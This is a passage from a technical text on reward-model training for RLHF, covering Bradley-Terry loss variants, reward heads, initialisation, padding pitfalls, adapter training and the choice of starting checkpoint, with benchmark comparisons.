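| Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
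| Margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss gained 1.2 points over the plain loss in one comparison and 1.0 in the other. These figures are somewhat optimistic because, after trying three learning rates, the team tested four checkpoints from each run on RewardBench and reported the best. The same selection applied to all three losses, so it doesn't explain why the scaled loss came first, but it adds noise to gaps of about a point. The team also adapted the three losses to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the pairs without a reward model. The resulting policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with an uncertainty of nearly 3 points.

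Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA kept the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference, citing their own HelpSteer2 result, so this choice is not a second measurement. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the loss independently in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, training three backbones of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of the two HelpSteer datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin loss on RewardBench in five of the six settings but lost to it on RM-Bench in four.

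The scaled loss can also recover some information about how much a preference matters. In the Pell Grant example, the reward gap for the mention that minimises the plain loss is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If the 20% who benefit answer "much better" and the other 80% answer "slightly better", weights of 3 and 1 change this gap to log(0.6/0.8), or −0.29. The mention still gets the lower reward because its benefit is ten times as large as the annoyance but gets only three times the weight.

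### Soft labels and label smoothing

Margins and weights both assume that the label is correct. A soft label instead sets a target probability p that the chosen response is better, and the loss becomes a cross-entropy:

−p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ).

The derivative of the soft-label loss with respect to the reward gap Δ is σ(Δ) − p, where p is the target probability. The loss is therefore minimised at Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), which is log 9, or about 2.20, for a target of 0.9. With a hard label, p = 1 and the derivative is negative at every finite gap, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

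For the two notes, a target of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.431 and a gradient weight of 0.189, down from 0.289. Training still widens the gap when it is below 2.20, but narrows it when it is above 2.20. The loss for a pair with this target can't fall below 0.325, so loss values from runs with different targets are not comparable.

The target p can be the share of annotators who preferred a response, such as 0.67 if two of three chose the polite note. Strength labels can also be converted to targets. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a scheme with targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four strength levels, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Label smoothing needs no extra labels because it gives every pair the same target, 1 − ε, for some small ε. Iterative data smoothing uses the model's own predictions to change the targets during training.

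Smoothing makes the score gap too small when the data already contain genuine disagreement. If 71.1% of people prefer the polite note and ε is 0.1, the average target is 0.669 and the score gap that minimises the loss shrinks from 0.9 to 0.70. The polite note still scores higher, but the predicted share of people who prefer it is too low.

Averaged over Afsharrad and colleagues' six settings, soft labels based on preference strength scored 73.8 on RewardBench, below the margin loss (75.4) and the scaled loss (76.8). The soft-label scores ranged from 69.4 to 80.7 across settings, so the ranking is uncertain. The soft-label targets were also arbitrary, and targets based on the actual share of votes might do better.

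Many developers drop uncertain pairs. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when the 10% of tasks with the most annotator disagreement were added back. That comparison used single labels with strength weights, so it is unclear whether soft labels could have made those pairs useful.

### Ties

Annotators can record a tie only if they are offered a third answer, "about equal", which many datasets don't include. Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2 so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Even so, 22% of the pairs had an average preference that rounded to zero, and the team excluded them from training.

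The simplest way to keep tied pairs is to give them a soft label of 0.5, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal. If the annotator had called the two notes equal, the loss would be 0.791 and the gradient would narrow the gap between their scores with a weight of 0.211.

A statistical model of ties gives them their own probability. Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley-Terry adds a threshold η. In terms of scores, its three probabilities are

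P(first wins) = σ(Δ − η),
P(second wins) = σ(−Δ − η),
P(tie) = 1 − P(first wins) − P(second wins).

Here Δ is the first response's score minus the second's. With η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.9, the polite note wins 59.9% of the time, the threat wins 19.8%, and 20.3% of comparisons are ties. A tie label has a loss of −log 0.203, or 1.592. The gradient narrows the gap with a weight of 0.401, the difference between the two win probabilities.

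Davidson's 1970 extension makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(tie) = ν√(p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ + ν√(p₁p₂)),

where ν sets how common ties are. The practical difference is how much a tie counts. Under Rao and Kupper's model, a tie adds as much to the loss as one full win for each side, apart from a constant. Under Davidson's, it adds half a win for each side, as the 0.5 target does.

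Preference accuracy doesn't measure how well a reward model handles ties, because a tied pair has no correct order. Handling ties well could still help in reinforcement learning, where a policy may otherwise optimize for score differences that no reader cares about. On pairs at Llama 2's lowest level of preference strength, the reward model agreed with annotators only 54.5% of the time, so hard labels on such pairs carry little information.

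### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the idea of a tie band to every strength level. Their ordinal regression model divides the possible score gaps into ranges and learns the thresholds between them along with the reward model. It needs the same labels as the margin loss, but nobody has to choose the margins.

Suppose the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative values for the other response. The probability of the middle level is

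P("better") = σ(Δ − 1.5) − σ(Δ − 3),

and the loss is the negative log-probability of the level the annotator chose. At a gap of 0.9, the model assigns 10.9% to "much better", 24.5% to "better", 24.4% to "slightly better" and 20.3% to a tie. The tie probability is the same as Rao and Kupper's with η = 0.5.

The annotator chose "much better", so the loss is −log 0.109, or 2.216, the same as with a margin of 3. The margin loss is the negative log-probability that the annotator chose *at least* the marked level, so it does rest on a model of annotators, which Afsharrad and colleagues criticise it for lacking. For a "slightly better" label, the ordinal loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0, halfway between the label's two thresholds, whereas the margin loss omits the upper threshold and keeps falling as the gap grows.

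These are the averages over the same six settings:

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Learned thresholds had the highest average on both benchmarks but came first in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons. Learning separate thresholds for the two directions gave lower averages on both benchmarks than the symmetric version.

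Afsharrad and colleagues' main results do not include the plain loss. In a separate comparison on RewardBench, a plain model made 433 errors and the ordinal model made 282. The average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 3.83 for the plain model and 0.50 for the ordinal model. However, they trained for eight epochs, and Wang and colleagues had found that training for more than one epoch on HelpSteer2-Preference sharply raised the validation loss. Training that long on hard labels can inflate the plain model's gaps, so the comparison probably overstates the ordinal loss's benefit over a well-trained plain model.

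Learned thresholds also work when annotators grade too strictly or too generously. Shifting the training labels by one level gave RewardBench averages between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 on clean labels. But one set of thresholds cannot fit two groups of annotators with different grading habits, which may be a problem for HelpSteer3.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Some annotators rank several responses at once. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. If r₁ is the score of the top response and r_K that of the last, the probability of the ranking is the product, over positions k from 1 to K, of

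exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_(k+1)) + … + exp(r_K)).

The loss is the negative logarithm of that product. If we add a blunt note with a score of 0.8 to the two existing notes, the polite note ranks first with probability 0.497, and the blunt note then ranks above the threat with probability 0.599. The whole ranking has probability 0.297 and a loss of 1.213. With only two responses, the only factor that isn't 1 is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), the Bradley-Terry probability, so the loss for the polite note and the threat is again 0.341.

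The usual alternative to a Plackett-Luce loss is to split each ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs, and OpenAI trained on each prompt's pairs together to limit overfitting. Splitting treats the pairs as separate judgements, although they all come from one ranking. Plackett-Luce avoids this by modelling the whole ranking, but like Bradley-Terry, it handles near-identical responses poorly. Lambert names the Starling models as an early use of the Plackett-Luce loss but doesn't compare its accuracy with that of the pairwise loss.

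### Fixing the zero point

The zero point of a Bradley-Terry model's scores is arbitrary. In the HelpSteer2 work, the best model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one, so that score did not indicate a terrible answer.

A centring penalty keeps scores near zero during training. It adds

λ(r_chosen + r_rejected)²

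to each pair's loss, where λ is a small number such as 0.01. It needs no extra label. The two notes' scores sum to 1.7, so the penalty is 0.029 and the total loss is 0.370. The plain loss depends only on the difference between the scores and the penalty only on their sum. For an isolated pair, training can therefore move the scores towards 0.45 and −0.45 without changing the gap. If a response appears in several pairs, the penalty also shrinks the gaps slightly.

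The other method shifts the scores after training. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, subtracted a constant so that the human-written reference summaries in its dataset averaged 0. A positive score then meant that a summary scored above the average reference. If reference replies to the neighbour averaged 0.7, subtracting 0.7 would move the two notes' scores from 1.3 and 0.4 to 0.6 and −0.3. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, using its annotators' demonstrations as the reference.

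Both methods are meant to keep reinforcement learning rewards in a predictable range, not to improve preference accuracy. For Llama 2, Meta went further and whitened the scores, subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread. The division changes the gaps between scores, and therefore the strength of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Meta reports that whitening made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the penalty.

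### Scores on a rating scale

For zero to mean the same thing for every prompt, a reward model must be trained on ratings of individual responses. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, about the same as the model trained with the scaled loss. They recommend this kind of model for filtering a fine-tuning set with a fixed threshold. However, later Bradley-Terry training does not preserve the rating scale. The model whose scores went as low as −33.5 had started from this ratings model.

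*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the scale fixed by changing the output. The language model retains its next-token layer and gives a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings. The probability that the chosen response wins is the sum, over every rating s, of

P(chosen gets s) × P(rejected gets less than s).

Suppose the polite note gets a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 2 with probability 0.4, while the threat gets a 2 or a 1 with equal probability. The polite note wins with probability 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the loss is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that both get a 2. The loss treats this tie as a failure, so training pushes the two sets of ratings apart.

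This basic version needs only ordinary preference pairs. Labelling each response "good", "normal" or "bad" can tie the ratings to absolute quality. Adding these labels raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes, but lowered the RewardBench score at every size.

The 32-billion-parameter version averages 68.5 on those three benchmarks, against 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The whole lead comes from one benchmark, RMB, where it scores 75.6 against 57.9. The Bradley-Terry model scores higher on the other two, which test agreement with human preferences (68.3 against 63.9) and correctness (66.7 against 66.1). The models also differ in size and training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

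### How much support each variant has

The margin term has been independently tested against the plain loss more than any other variant, and the tests consistently show little benefit. Meta measured a gain of half a point and later removed the term, while NVIDIA measured no gain from one starting point and 0.3 points from the other. The scaled loss has a larger measured gain, but only one paper compares it with the plain loss, and it performed roughly as well as the margin term in the independent test. The scaled loss is still the most reasonable variant to try when a dataset already has strength labels.

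Learned thresholds and the probabilistic rating model are each supported by only one 2026 paper, and neither paper has a well-matched plain-loss baseline. Soft labels keep gaps finite in theory, but no result here shows that they improve accuracy over the plain loss. Tie models and Plackett-Luce also have no measured accuracy gain here, but they can use labels that the plain loss would discard or split up. Centring has been used repeatedly to prepare for reinforcement learning, at OpenAI and in Meta's whitening. Lambert judges that none of the modifications has become a single best practice, which leaves the plain loss as the default.

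## Turning a language model into a scorer: the reward head

Every version of the loss uses one score per response, but a language model's output layer produces a number for every token in the vocabulary. The reward head replaces that layer and produces the score.

### Replacing the output layer

A language model with 8 billion parameters typically has a hidden state of d = 4,096 numbers at each token. Its output layer multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. With 128,000 entries, the matrix has about 524 million weights. The reward head, w·h + b, has only one row of 4,096 weights plus the constant b.

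*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that most modern language models use the same matrix for the output layer and the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors. In those models, the matrix stays in the backbone because it is still needed to embed the input.

According to Lambert, the most common implementation resembles the sequence-classification class in Transformers, Hugging Face's language model library. The class normally sorts texts into categories, but with only one category it outputs a single score. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training with preferences and rewards, automatically sets the number of categories to 1, according to its RewardTrainer documentation. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) used the same design, adding a randomly initialised head to both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

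A language model can produce a score without a new linear layer. Lambert describes a 2021 model for checking grade-school mathematics that kept the next-token layer and added only two parameters, a gain and a bias applied to its outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no reward head. Its implicit score is a constant times the log of the ratio of the probability the trained policy assigns to the response to the probability the SFT model assigns to it.

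In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model with a scalar head and a DPO model on the same summarisation preferences in the same order. DPO's implicit score had lower validation accuracy at all three model sizes. They suspect that one reason is the head, which can easily change a score by a large amount, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. They fixed DPO's extra setting, β, at 0.05, and a better value might have narrowed the difference.

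### Why the score comes from the last token

Most current language models process text from left to right. The hidden state at each token depends on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response.

Suppose the request for a note to the neighbour takes 20 tokens. The hidden state at token 20 is the same whether the polite note or the threat follows. If the score were read there, both responses would get the same score, so their gradients would cancel. A score read at the fifth token of the response would reflect a greeting but not the threat to call the landlord.

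The last token is usually an end-of-text token, which marks the response as complete. Huang and colleagues read the score only at this token, as OpenAI did in its summarisation work. They also cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems use a special token for the reward. Any token works if it always comes last, including during training.

The head can also compute a number at each of the other tokens, but the loss never trains those numbers. Huang and colleagues report them for a summary that ends "leave me alone?". The values at "leave", "me", "alone" and "?" are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83 and 0.24, and the actual score, at the end-of-text token, is 0.65. Values before the end were almost always negative in all their models, so the rise doesn't mean that the summary improved.

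Encoders don't have this restriction because each token can draw on the text on both sides of it. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares an encoder with a left-to-right model, each with a classification head, at judging whether prompts are safe. With all weights trained, the encoder led by 7.4 points at the smallest training budget and 3.9 at the largest. Judging prompt safety is a different task from ranking responses, though, and two such models usually differ in more than reading direction. Reward models mostly use left-to-right backbones because the strongest pretrained language models are left-to-right.

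### One training step

One training step scores both responses with the same weights:

```
texts     = [format(prompt, chosen), format(prompt, rejected)]
            # both end with the end-of-text token
ids, mask = tokenise(texts, padding = right)
            # mask: 1 for a real token, 0 for padding
hidden    = backbone(ids, mask)           # 2 x length x d
last      = (sum of mask in each row) - 1 # positions count from 0
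h_c, h_r  = hidden[0, last[0]], hidden[1, last[1]]
score_c   = w·h_c + b
score_r   = w·h_r + b
loss      = softplus(score_r - score_c)   # = -log σ(Δ)
compute the gradients and update w and the backbone
```

Padding makes the two rows the same length so the computer can process them together. If the prompt and the polite note take 45 tokens and the prompt and the threat take 36, the second row gets nine padding tokens. TRL does this for many pairs at once, with the chosen responses in the first half of the batch and the rejected ones in the second.

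The network scores each of the two texts separately. Only the loss combines the scores, by subtracting one from the other. The trained model can therefore score a single response without a second one for comparison.

### The head's initial weights

The backbone starts with pretrained weights, but the new head's weights need initial values. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew them at random from a normal distribution. Huang and colleagues quote the paper's formula as N(0, 1/(d+1)), where 0 is the mean and 1/(d+1) describes the spread.

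In mathematics, the second number in N(0, 1/(d + 1)) is usually the variance. With d = 4,096, each weight then has a standard deviation of 1/√4,097, or 0.0156. If the entries of the hidden state are about 1 in size, its length is √4,096 = 64, and the first score has a typical size of 64 × 0.0156 = 1. But PyTorch and similar libraries take the standard deviation as the second number. With that reading, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.00024, and the first score has a typical size of 0.016.

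Huang and colleagues adopt the larger spread. They write the distribution as N(0, 1/√(d+1)), where the second parameter is the standard deviation, and call the original formula a typo because OpenAI's code contains the square root. But if the second parameter in the original formula is a variance, the two formulas describe the same distribution and there was no typo. Either way, scores start with a spread near 1. Lambert's example code uses PyTorch's standard linear layer, whose default weights give scores a spread of about 0.6.

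The size of the reward head's initial weights affects the first loss and how much gradient reaches the backbone. The gradient with respect to the chosen response's final hidden state is −σ(−Δ)w, where w is the head's weight vector and Δ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The gradient for the rejected response has the opposite sign. For a given Δ, the size of both gradients is proportional to the norm of w.

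| Standard deviation of initial weights | Typical first score | Average first loss | Typical gradient at each final hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0156 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.00024 | 0.016 | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The 0.81 figure is for a score gap that also has a spread of 1. Two responses to one prompt often have similar hidden states, which makes the gap smaller and brings the first loss closer to log 2 (0.693). If the first loss is 3, the hidden states are probably much larger than assumed or the code has a bug.

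If the head's weights start at zero, the first step trains only the head. The backbone receives no gradient because the hidden state is multiplied by zero and so cannot affect the score. The head's gradient is −½(h_c − h_r), so its weights are no longer zero after the first update, and the backbone starts learning at the second.

With very small weights, the backbone receives a gradient from the start, but it is about 64 times smaller than with the larger spread. Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that reduces the effect of this difference by dividing each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. Adam adds a small constant to the divisor (0.00001 in Huang and colleagues' runs), so only gradients near or below that constant produce noticeably smaller steps.

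A head that starts small or at zero also catches up quickly. At Huang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.000003, Adam's first step moves each head weight by about that amount in the direction that widens the gap between the two responses' scores. If the responses' hidden states differ by about 1 in each of 4,096 entries, the step widens the gap by about 0.01. A hundred steps in the same direction would widen it by about 1.

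A random head initially pushes the backbone in a random direction, which might damage useful pretrained features, so there is an argument for starting small. The argument for the larger spread is mostly that it has worked. Huang and colleagues used it in every run, so their results don't show whether zeros would do as well. Stiennon and colleagues found that the initial draw affected the results. Zeros would remove that source of variation, which is some reason to try them.

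*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends initial weights near zero for the value head, which predicts future reward during reinforcement learning, because bad early predictions can destabilise the policy's training. A reward model finishes training before any policy uses it, so its early predictions can't cause this problem. The guide also suggests N(0, 1/√d) for starting near zero, but if 1/√d is the standard deviation, the outputs will be about 1 in size.

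Developers can also start from a head that has already been trained. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which works with images and text, compares new heads with previously trained ones. At 2 billion parameters, the two scored within 0.3 points. At 4 billion, where 2,400 training pairs were too few to reach the optimum, the previously trained head led by 7 points, so the starting weights matter most when training stops early.

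### Faults that a falling loss can hide

A network can lower its loss using any information it receives, including information that won't be available when developers use the model. Several common mistakes therefore leave the training curves looking normal.

One mistake is to read the score from the last column of the batch instead of the last real token. For the polite note, which has no padding, this is correct. For the threat, the score comes from the ninth padding token. That position can still attend to the text before it, so the model can learn something about the threat, but it can also learn that padding marks the shorter response. In Huang and colleagues' data, the median chosen response has 32 tokens and the median rejected one 30, so favouring the longer response would probably help a little during training. When the model later scores one response at a time, without padding, it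 no longer has this clue.

Counting the real tokens avoids the problem only if the padding is on the right, as in Lambert's code. If the nine padding tokens come first, the same calculation takes the score nine tokens before the end of the threat. Developers can test for both faults by scoring a response alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. Small differences are normal. Huang and colleagues' largest model gave scores that differed by 0.0005 on average between left and right padding.

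The choice of padding token can cause a similar error. TRL pads with the end-of-text token if the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) has no padding token of its own. Huang and colleagues advise against using one token for both, mainly because SFT code ignores padding, so the model would never learn to stop. A shared token can also cause errors in reward models. Their code searches for the first padding token and reads the score one position before it. With a shared token, it would read the score at the last word or punctuation mark, which in the "leave me alone?" example gives 0.24 instead of 0.65. In a chat format that closes every turn with that token, the search would stop before the response begins, and the loss would stay at 0.693.

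A missing end-of-text token is most likely to cause trouble after training, when a policy reaches its length limit mid-sentence. The score then comes from a token whose output the loss never trained. Lambert lists regular truncation as a failure mode of RLHF because it makes scores unpredictable. Huang and colleagues give every unfinished response a fixed score of −1, and suspect that OpenAI did the same.

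The fixed score for unfinished summaries has to be low enough that they don't beat finished ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the SFT model's summary scores −3.4 and the human reference −1.7, so an unfinished summary at −1 would beat both. This shouldn't happen on most posts, because reference summaries average zero after centring. It is harder to notice when only some of the training responses are missing the end-of-text token. If rejected responses are more often cut off by a length limit, and so lack the token, the model can learn to reward the token itself.

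Truncating long texts at the end can also damage the training pairs, because it removes part of the response along with its end-of-text token. If the prompt alone fills the limit, the two texts in a pair become identical. Stiennon and colleagues cut the post instead of the summary, and only at line breaks. Huang and colleagues do the same, and in their example, removing the last paragraph shortens a 519-token input to 449 tokens, below the limit of 512.

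TRL currently drops a pair by default if either text exceeds 1,024 tokens. This keeps the remaining responses whole, but the reward model never trains on long ones, and the loss doesn't show how many pairs were dropped. Developers who expect long answers can compare the number of pairs before and after filtering and raise the limit if necessary.

The chat template matters for the same reason as the end-of-text token. It adds markers that show where each turn begins and ends. TRL applies the template automatically to data stored as conversations, but not to plain text. If developers train on conversations and later score the prompt and response joined as plain text, the backbone receives an unfamiliar input and the score may come from a different final token. Adding the opening marker of the next turn has a similar effect. The safest check is to print the token IDs for the same response in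 training and in later use, and confirm that they match.

Dropout randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training. This adds noise to the comparison because dropout removes different values for each response, so even two copies of the same response would get different scores. If dropout stays on after training, scoring the same response twice also gives different results. TRL turns dropout off by default. Huang and colleagues also turned it off, mainly because reinforcement learning needs reproducible token probabilities, and kept it off in the reward model for consistency.

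### Training all weights, adapters or the head alone

The pseudocode updates every weight in the backbone, which takes a lot of memory. Adam stores two extra numbers for each trained weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs memory for another 16 billion numbers, plus the gradients.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. For a weight matrix W, it uses

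W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the addition. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank r is 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of W's 16.8 million. B usually starts at zero, so the backbone initially behaves exactly as before.

When a model is trained with adapters, its new reward head still needs ordinary training. TRL's documentation tells users to list the head, named "score", among the modules to train and save in full. Without that setting, the loss can still fall because the adapters may learn to work with a frozen random head. If the saved files don't include that head, reloading the model creates a new random one and the scores become meaningless.

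Freezing the head makes more sense when it is already trained. *HARVE* (2026) proposes editing the head of an existing reward model, while its comparison baselines freeze the head and train rank-16 LoRA adapters on 628 or 942 preference pairs. The baselines use a learning rate of 0.000005, while TRL's documentation suggests about 0.001 for adapters, 200 times as much. The low rate is reasonable because the baselines start from a model that can already score responses. TRL's default of 0.0001 is also worth checking when training all weights, since it is about 33 times the rate Huang and colleagues used.

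*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* compares LoRA and full training under controlled conditions, using a left-to-right model with a head. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts.

| Training budget | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Second | 75.6 | 76.6 |
| Third | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| Largest | 78.0 | 80.8 |

Full training and LoRA are hard to tell apart at the smaller budgets, but full training leads by almost three points at the larger ones. The new head is probably not the cause, because full training still led by 2.6 points at the largest budget when the model gave its verdict through the original next-token layer. When the model also wrote a reason, the difference disappeared (82.6 for full training and 82.7 for LoRA). Preference pairs might behave differently from safety labels, so these results are moderate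 evidence for training all weights when there is enough data and memory.

Training only the head takes much less compute because the backbone never changes, so developers can compute each final hidden state once and store it. The score gap becomes w·(h_c − h_r), and training is logistic regression on the differences between hidden states. The loss is then convex in w, so training can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, and the head's initial weights matter little if training runs long enough.

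A head trained on a frozen backbone can only use distinctions already present in the hidden state. *Less is Enough* (2026), which trains reward models on synthetic data, reports that LoRA improves RewardBench results more consistently than training the head alone. It attributes this to the frozen backbone's limited capacity to adapt.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports better results for frozen backbones. A head that read an earlier layer beat one on the last layer at every model size, possibly because the last layer is more specialised for predicting the next token. On one benchmark, full training matched the earlier-layer head only at 8 billion parameters and above, and on another it trailed at 32 billion. The 32-billion-parameter run stopped at step 150 of a planned 400, so the comparison is less decisive. A head on a frozen backbone is a good baseline that needs little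 compute, and trying several layers adds little more.

Some developers combine the approaches. For a model that scores images against their prompts, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) trains the head alone for one epoch, then trains it together with the last nine layers of the language model for three more. The head has already learned a useful direction when the backbone starts to change, which should keep the backbone closer to its pretrained weights. Starting the head at zero protects the backbone for only one step.

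## Choosing the checkpoint to start from

The reward head is new, but the backbone comes from an existing checkpoint. Developers can choose a pretrained model, an SFT model, a finished instruction-tuned model, or a model already trained on a large set of preferences that were cheap to collect. A preference dataset holds perhaps tens of thousands of pairs, while the backbone has learned from hundreds of billions of tokens or more, so this choice determines much of what the reward model can do.

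### What the backbone contributes

A language model has to represent many features of the preceding text to predict the next token well. After "Stop it or I will complain to the landlord", an angry reply is more likely than a thank-you, so a model that predicts replies well has some internal measure of hostility. A reward model initialized from this model then only has to learn from the preference pairs that annotators dislike hostility, not how to recognize it in English.

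Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a video game in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*. They trained an agent on 9,875 hours of recorded human play, then fine-tuned it on 300 successful runs across an island to one of three launch pads. A program labelled pairs of new runs. It ranked runs that ended at one chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then failures, and it ranked faster runs higher within each group. The researchers trained Bradley-Terry reward models on these labels, giving some the output of the agent's trained network and others random projections of the same images. The models that used the trained network predicted preferences more accurately at every number of comparisons, and they passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons.

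That number is unlikely to carry over to language, because the program never mislabelled a pair and the three pads are easy to tell apart. The researchers also compared every run in a set with every other, so 100 comparisons need only about 15 runs. The advantage over random projections is the more useful result.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with text in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. When they froze the backbone and trained only a head, accuracy on held-out pairs was 62.2% after training on 8,000 pairs and 63.8% after 400,000. Fifty times as many labels added only 1.6 points, so the head had already learned most of what it could from these features. When they also trained the backbone, using adapters, accuracy was 66.1% with 8,000 pairs and 72.1% with 400,000. For this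 model, using the inherited features takes few labels, but those features are not enough on their own.

### Pretrained, SFT and instruction-tuned models

A pretrained model is the simplest starting point, and it doesn't depend on anyone's later training choices. An SFT model has already been trained on the task and the response format. The policy usually starts from it too, so the reward model has already had some training on the kind of text it will score. Stiennon and colleagues started both their reward model and their policy from the same SFT model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls an SFT start standard practice and cites InstructGPT as an example.

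A finished instruction-tuned model has had more training, often including training on preferences. It may also have more of a capable policy's knowledge, which matters because a reward model can't reliably penalise factual errors without knowledge of the relevant facts. Recent projects have mostly chosen this option. Nemotron-Cascade's reward model started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and HelpSteer3's from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

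Malik and colleagues compared these starting points by training Bradley-Terry reward models on about 350,000 pairs, 270,000 judged by GPT-4o and 80,000 from the Skywork collection. On most of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The Focus part tests whether the reward model can recognize a response that stays on the question. The Ties part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that every right answer outscores every wrong one without large gaps among the right ones. The Tülu models and Llama Instruct were all trained from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B.

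| Starting checkpoint | Average | Ties | Focus | Safety | Maths | Precise instructions | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, pretrained | 64.9 | 54.1 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 61.2 | 36.2 | 72.0 |
| Tülu 8B after SFT | 68.2 | 60.6 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 73.3 |
| Tülu 8B after DPO | 68.7 | 64.0 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 62.8 | 38.8 | 75.2 |
| Tülu 8B after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 62.8 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 61.7 | 40.0 | 76.4 |
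| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 44.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 7B, pretrained | 68.2 | 71.1 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 68.3 | 36.2 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 71.6 | 44.4 | 74.7 |

Reward models started from instruct checkpoints scored higher than those started from pretrained ones, by 7.9 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen. About half of each gain came from Ties. Averaged over the other five parts of the benchmark, the gains were 5.1 and 2.7 points. Qwen's safety score fell with the instruct start. Starting from the Tülu SFT checkpoint instead of the pretrained one added 3.3 points. Starting from later Tülu checkpoints barely changed the average, but it raised factuality and lowered safety. According to Malik and colleagues, these shifts match the strengths of the Tülu models.

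Each row gives the best of several runs with different settings and random seeds, which favours checkpoints with more runs. Most of the early tuning used the Tülu SFT model, so this bias can't explain why it scored lower than Llama Instruct. But the two models' post-training differed in many ways, so the table doesn't show which difference helped.

The starting checkpoint can matter more than extra labels or a larger model. Llama 8B Instruct scored 70.5 with only the 80,000 Skywork pairs, while the Tülu 8B SFT model scored 68.2 with all 350,000. On the full data, the Tülu 70B SFT model scored 72.2, slightly below Llama 8B Instruct, although the team tried fewer settings at the larger size. In mathematics, Qwen 7B Instruct (71.6) beat Llama 70B Instruct (69.9). A developer who needs a reward model to judge mathematics should therefore choose a backbone for its mathematical ability rather than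 its general ranking.

### When the policy comes from a different line

The highest-scoring starting checkpoint was a poor choice when Malik and colleagues used the reward models for reinforcement learning. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy from the Tülu 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. They also measured best-of-16 sampling on a different set of tasks. The runs below all used the same learning rate and one epoch. Two figures in a cell come from two separate reward models.

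| Reward model's start | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B SFT | both sets | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | both sets | 72.9, 71.9 | 54.5, 55.8 | 56.4, 55.7 |
| Tülu 8B SFT | GPT-4o-judged set | 60.0, 59.1 | 59.5, 60.3 | 53.6, 53.0 |
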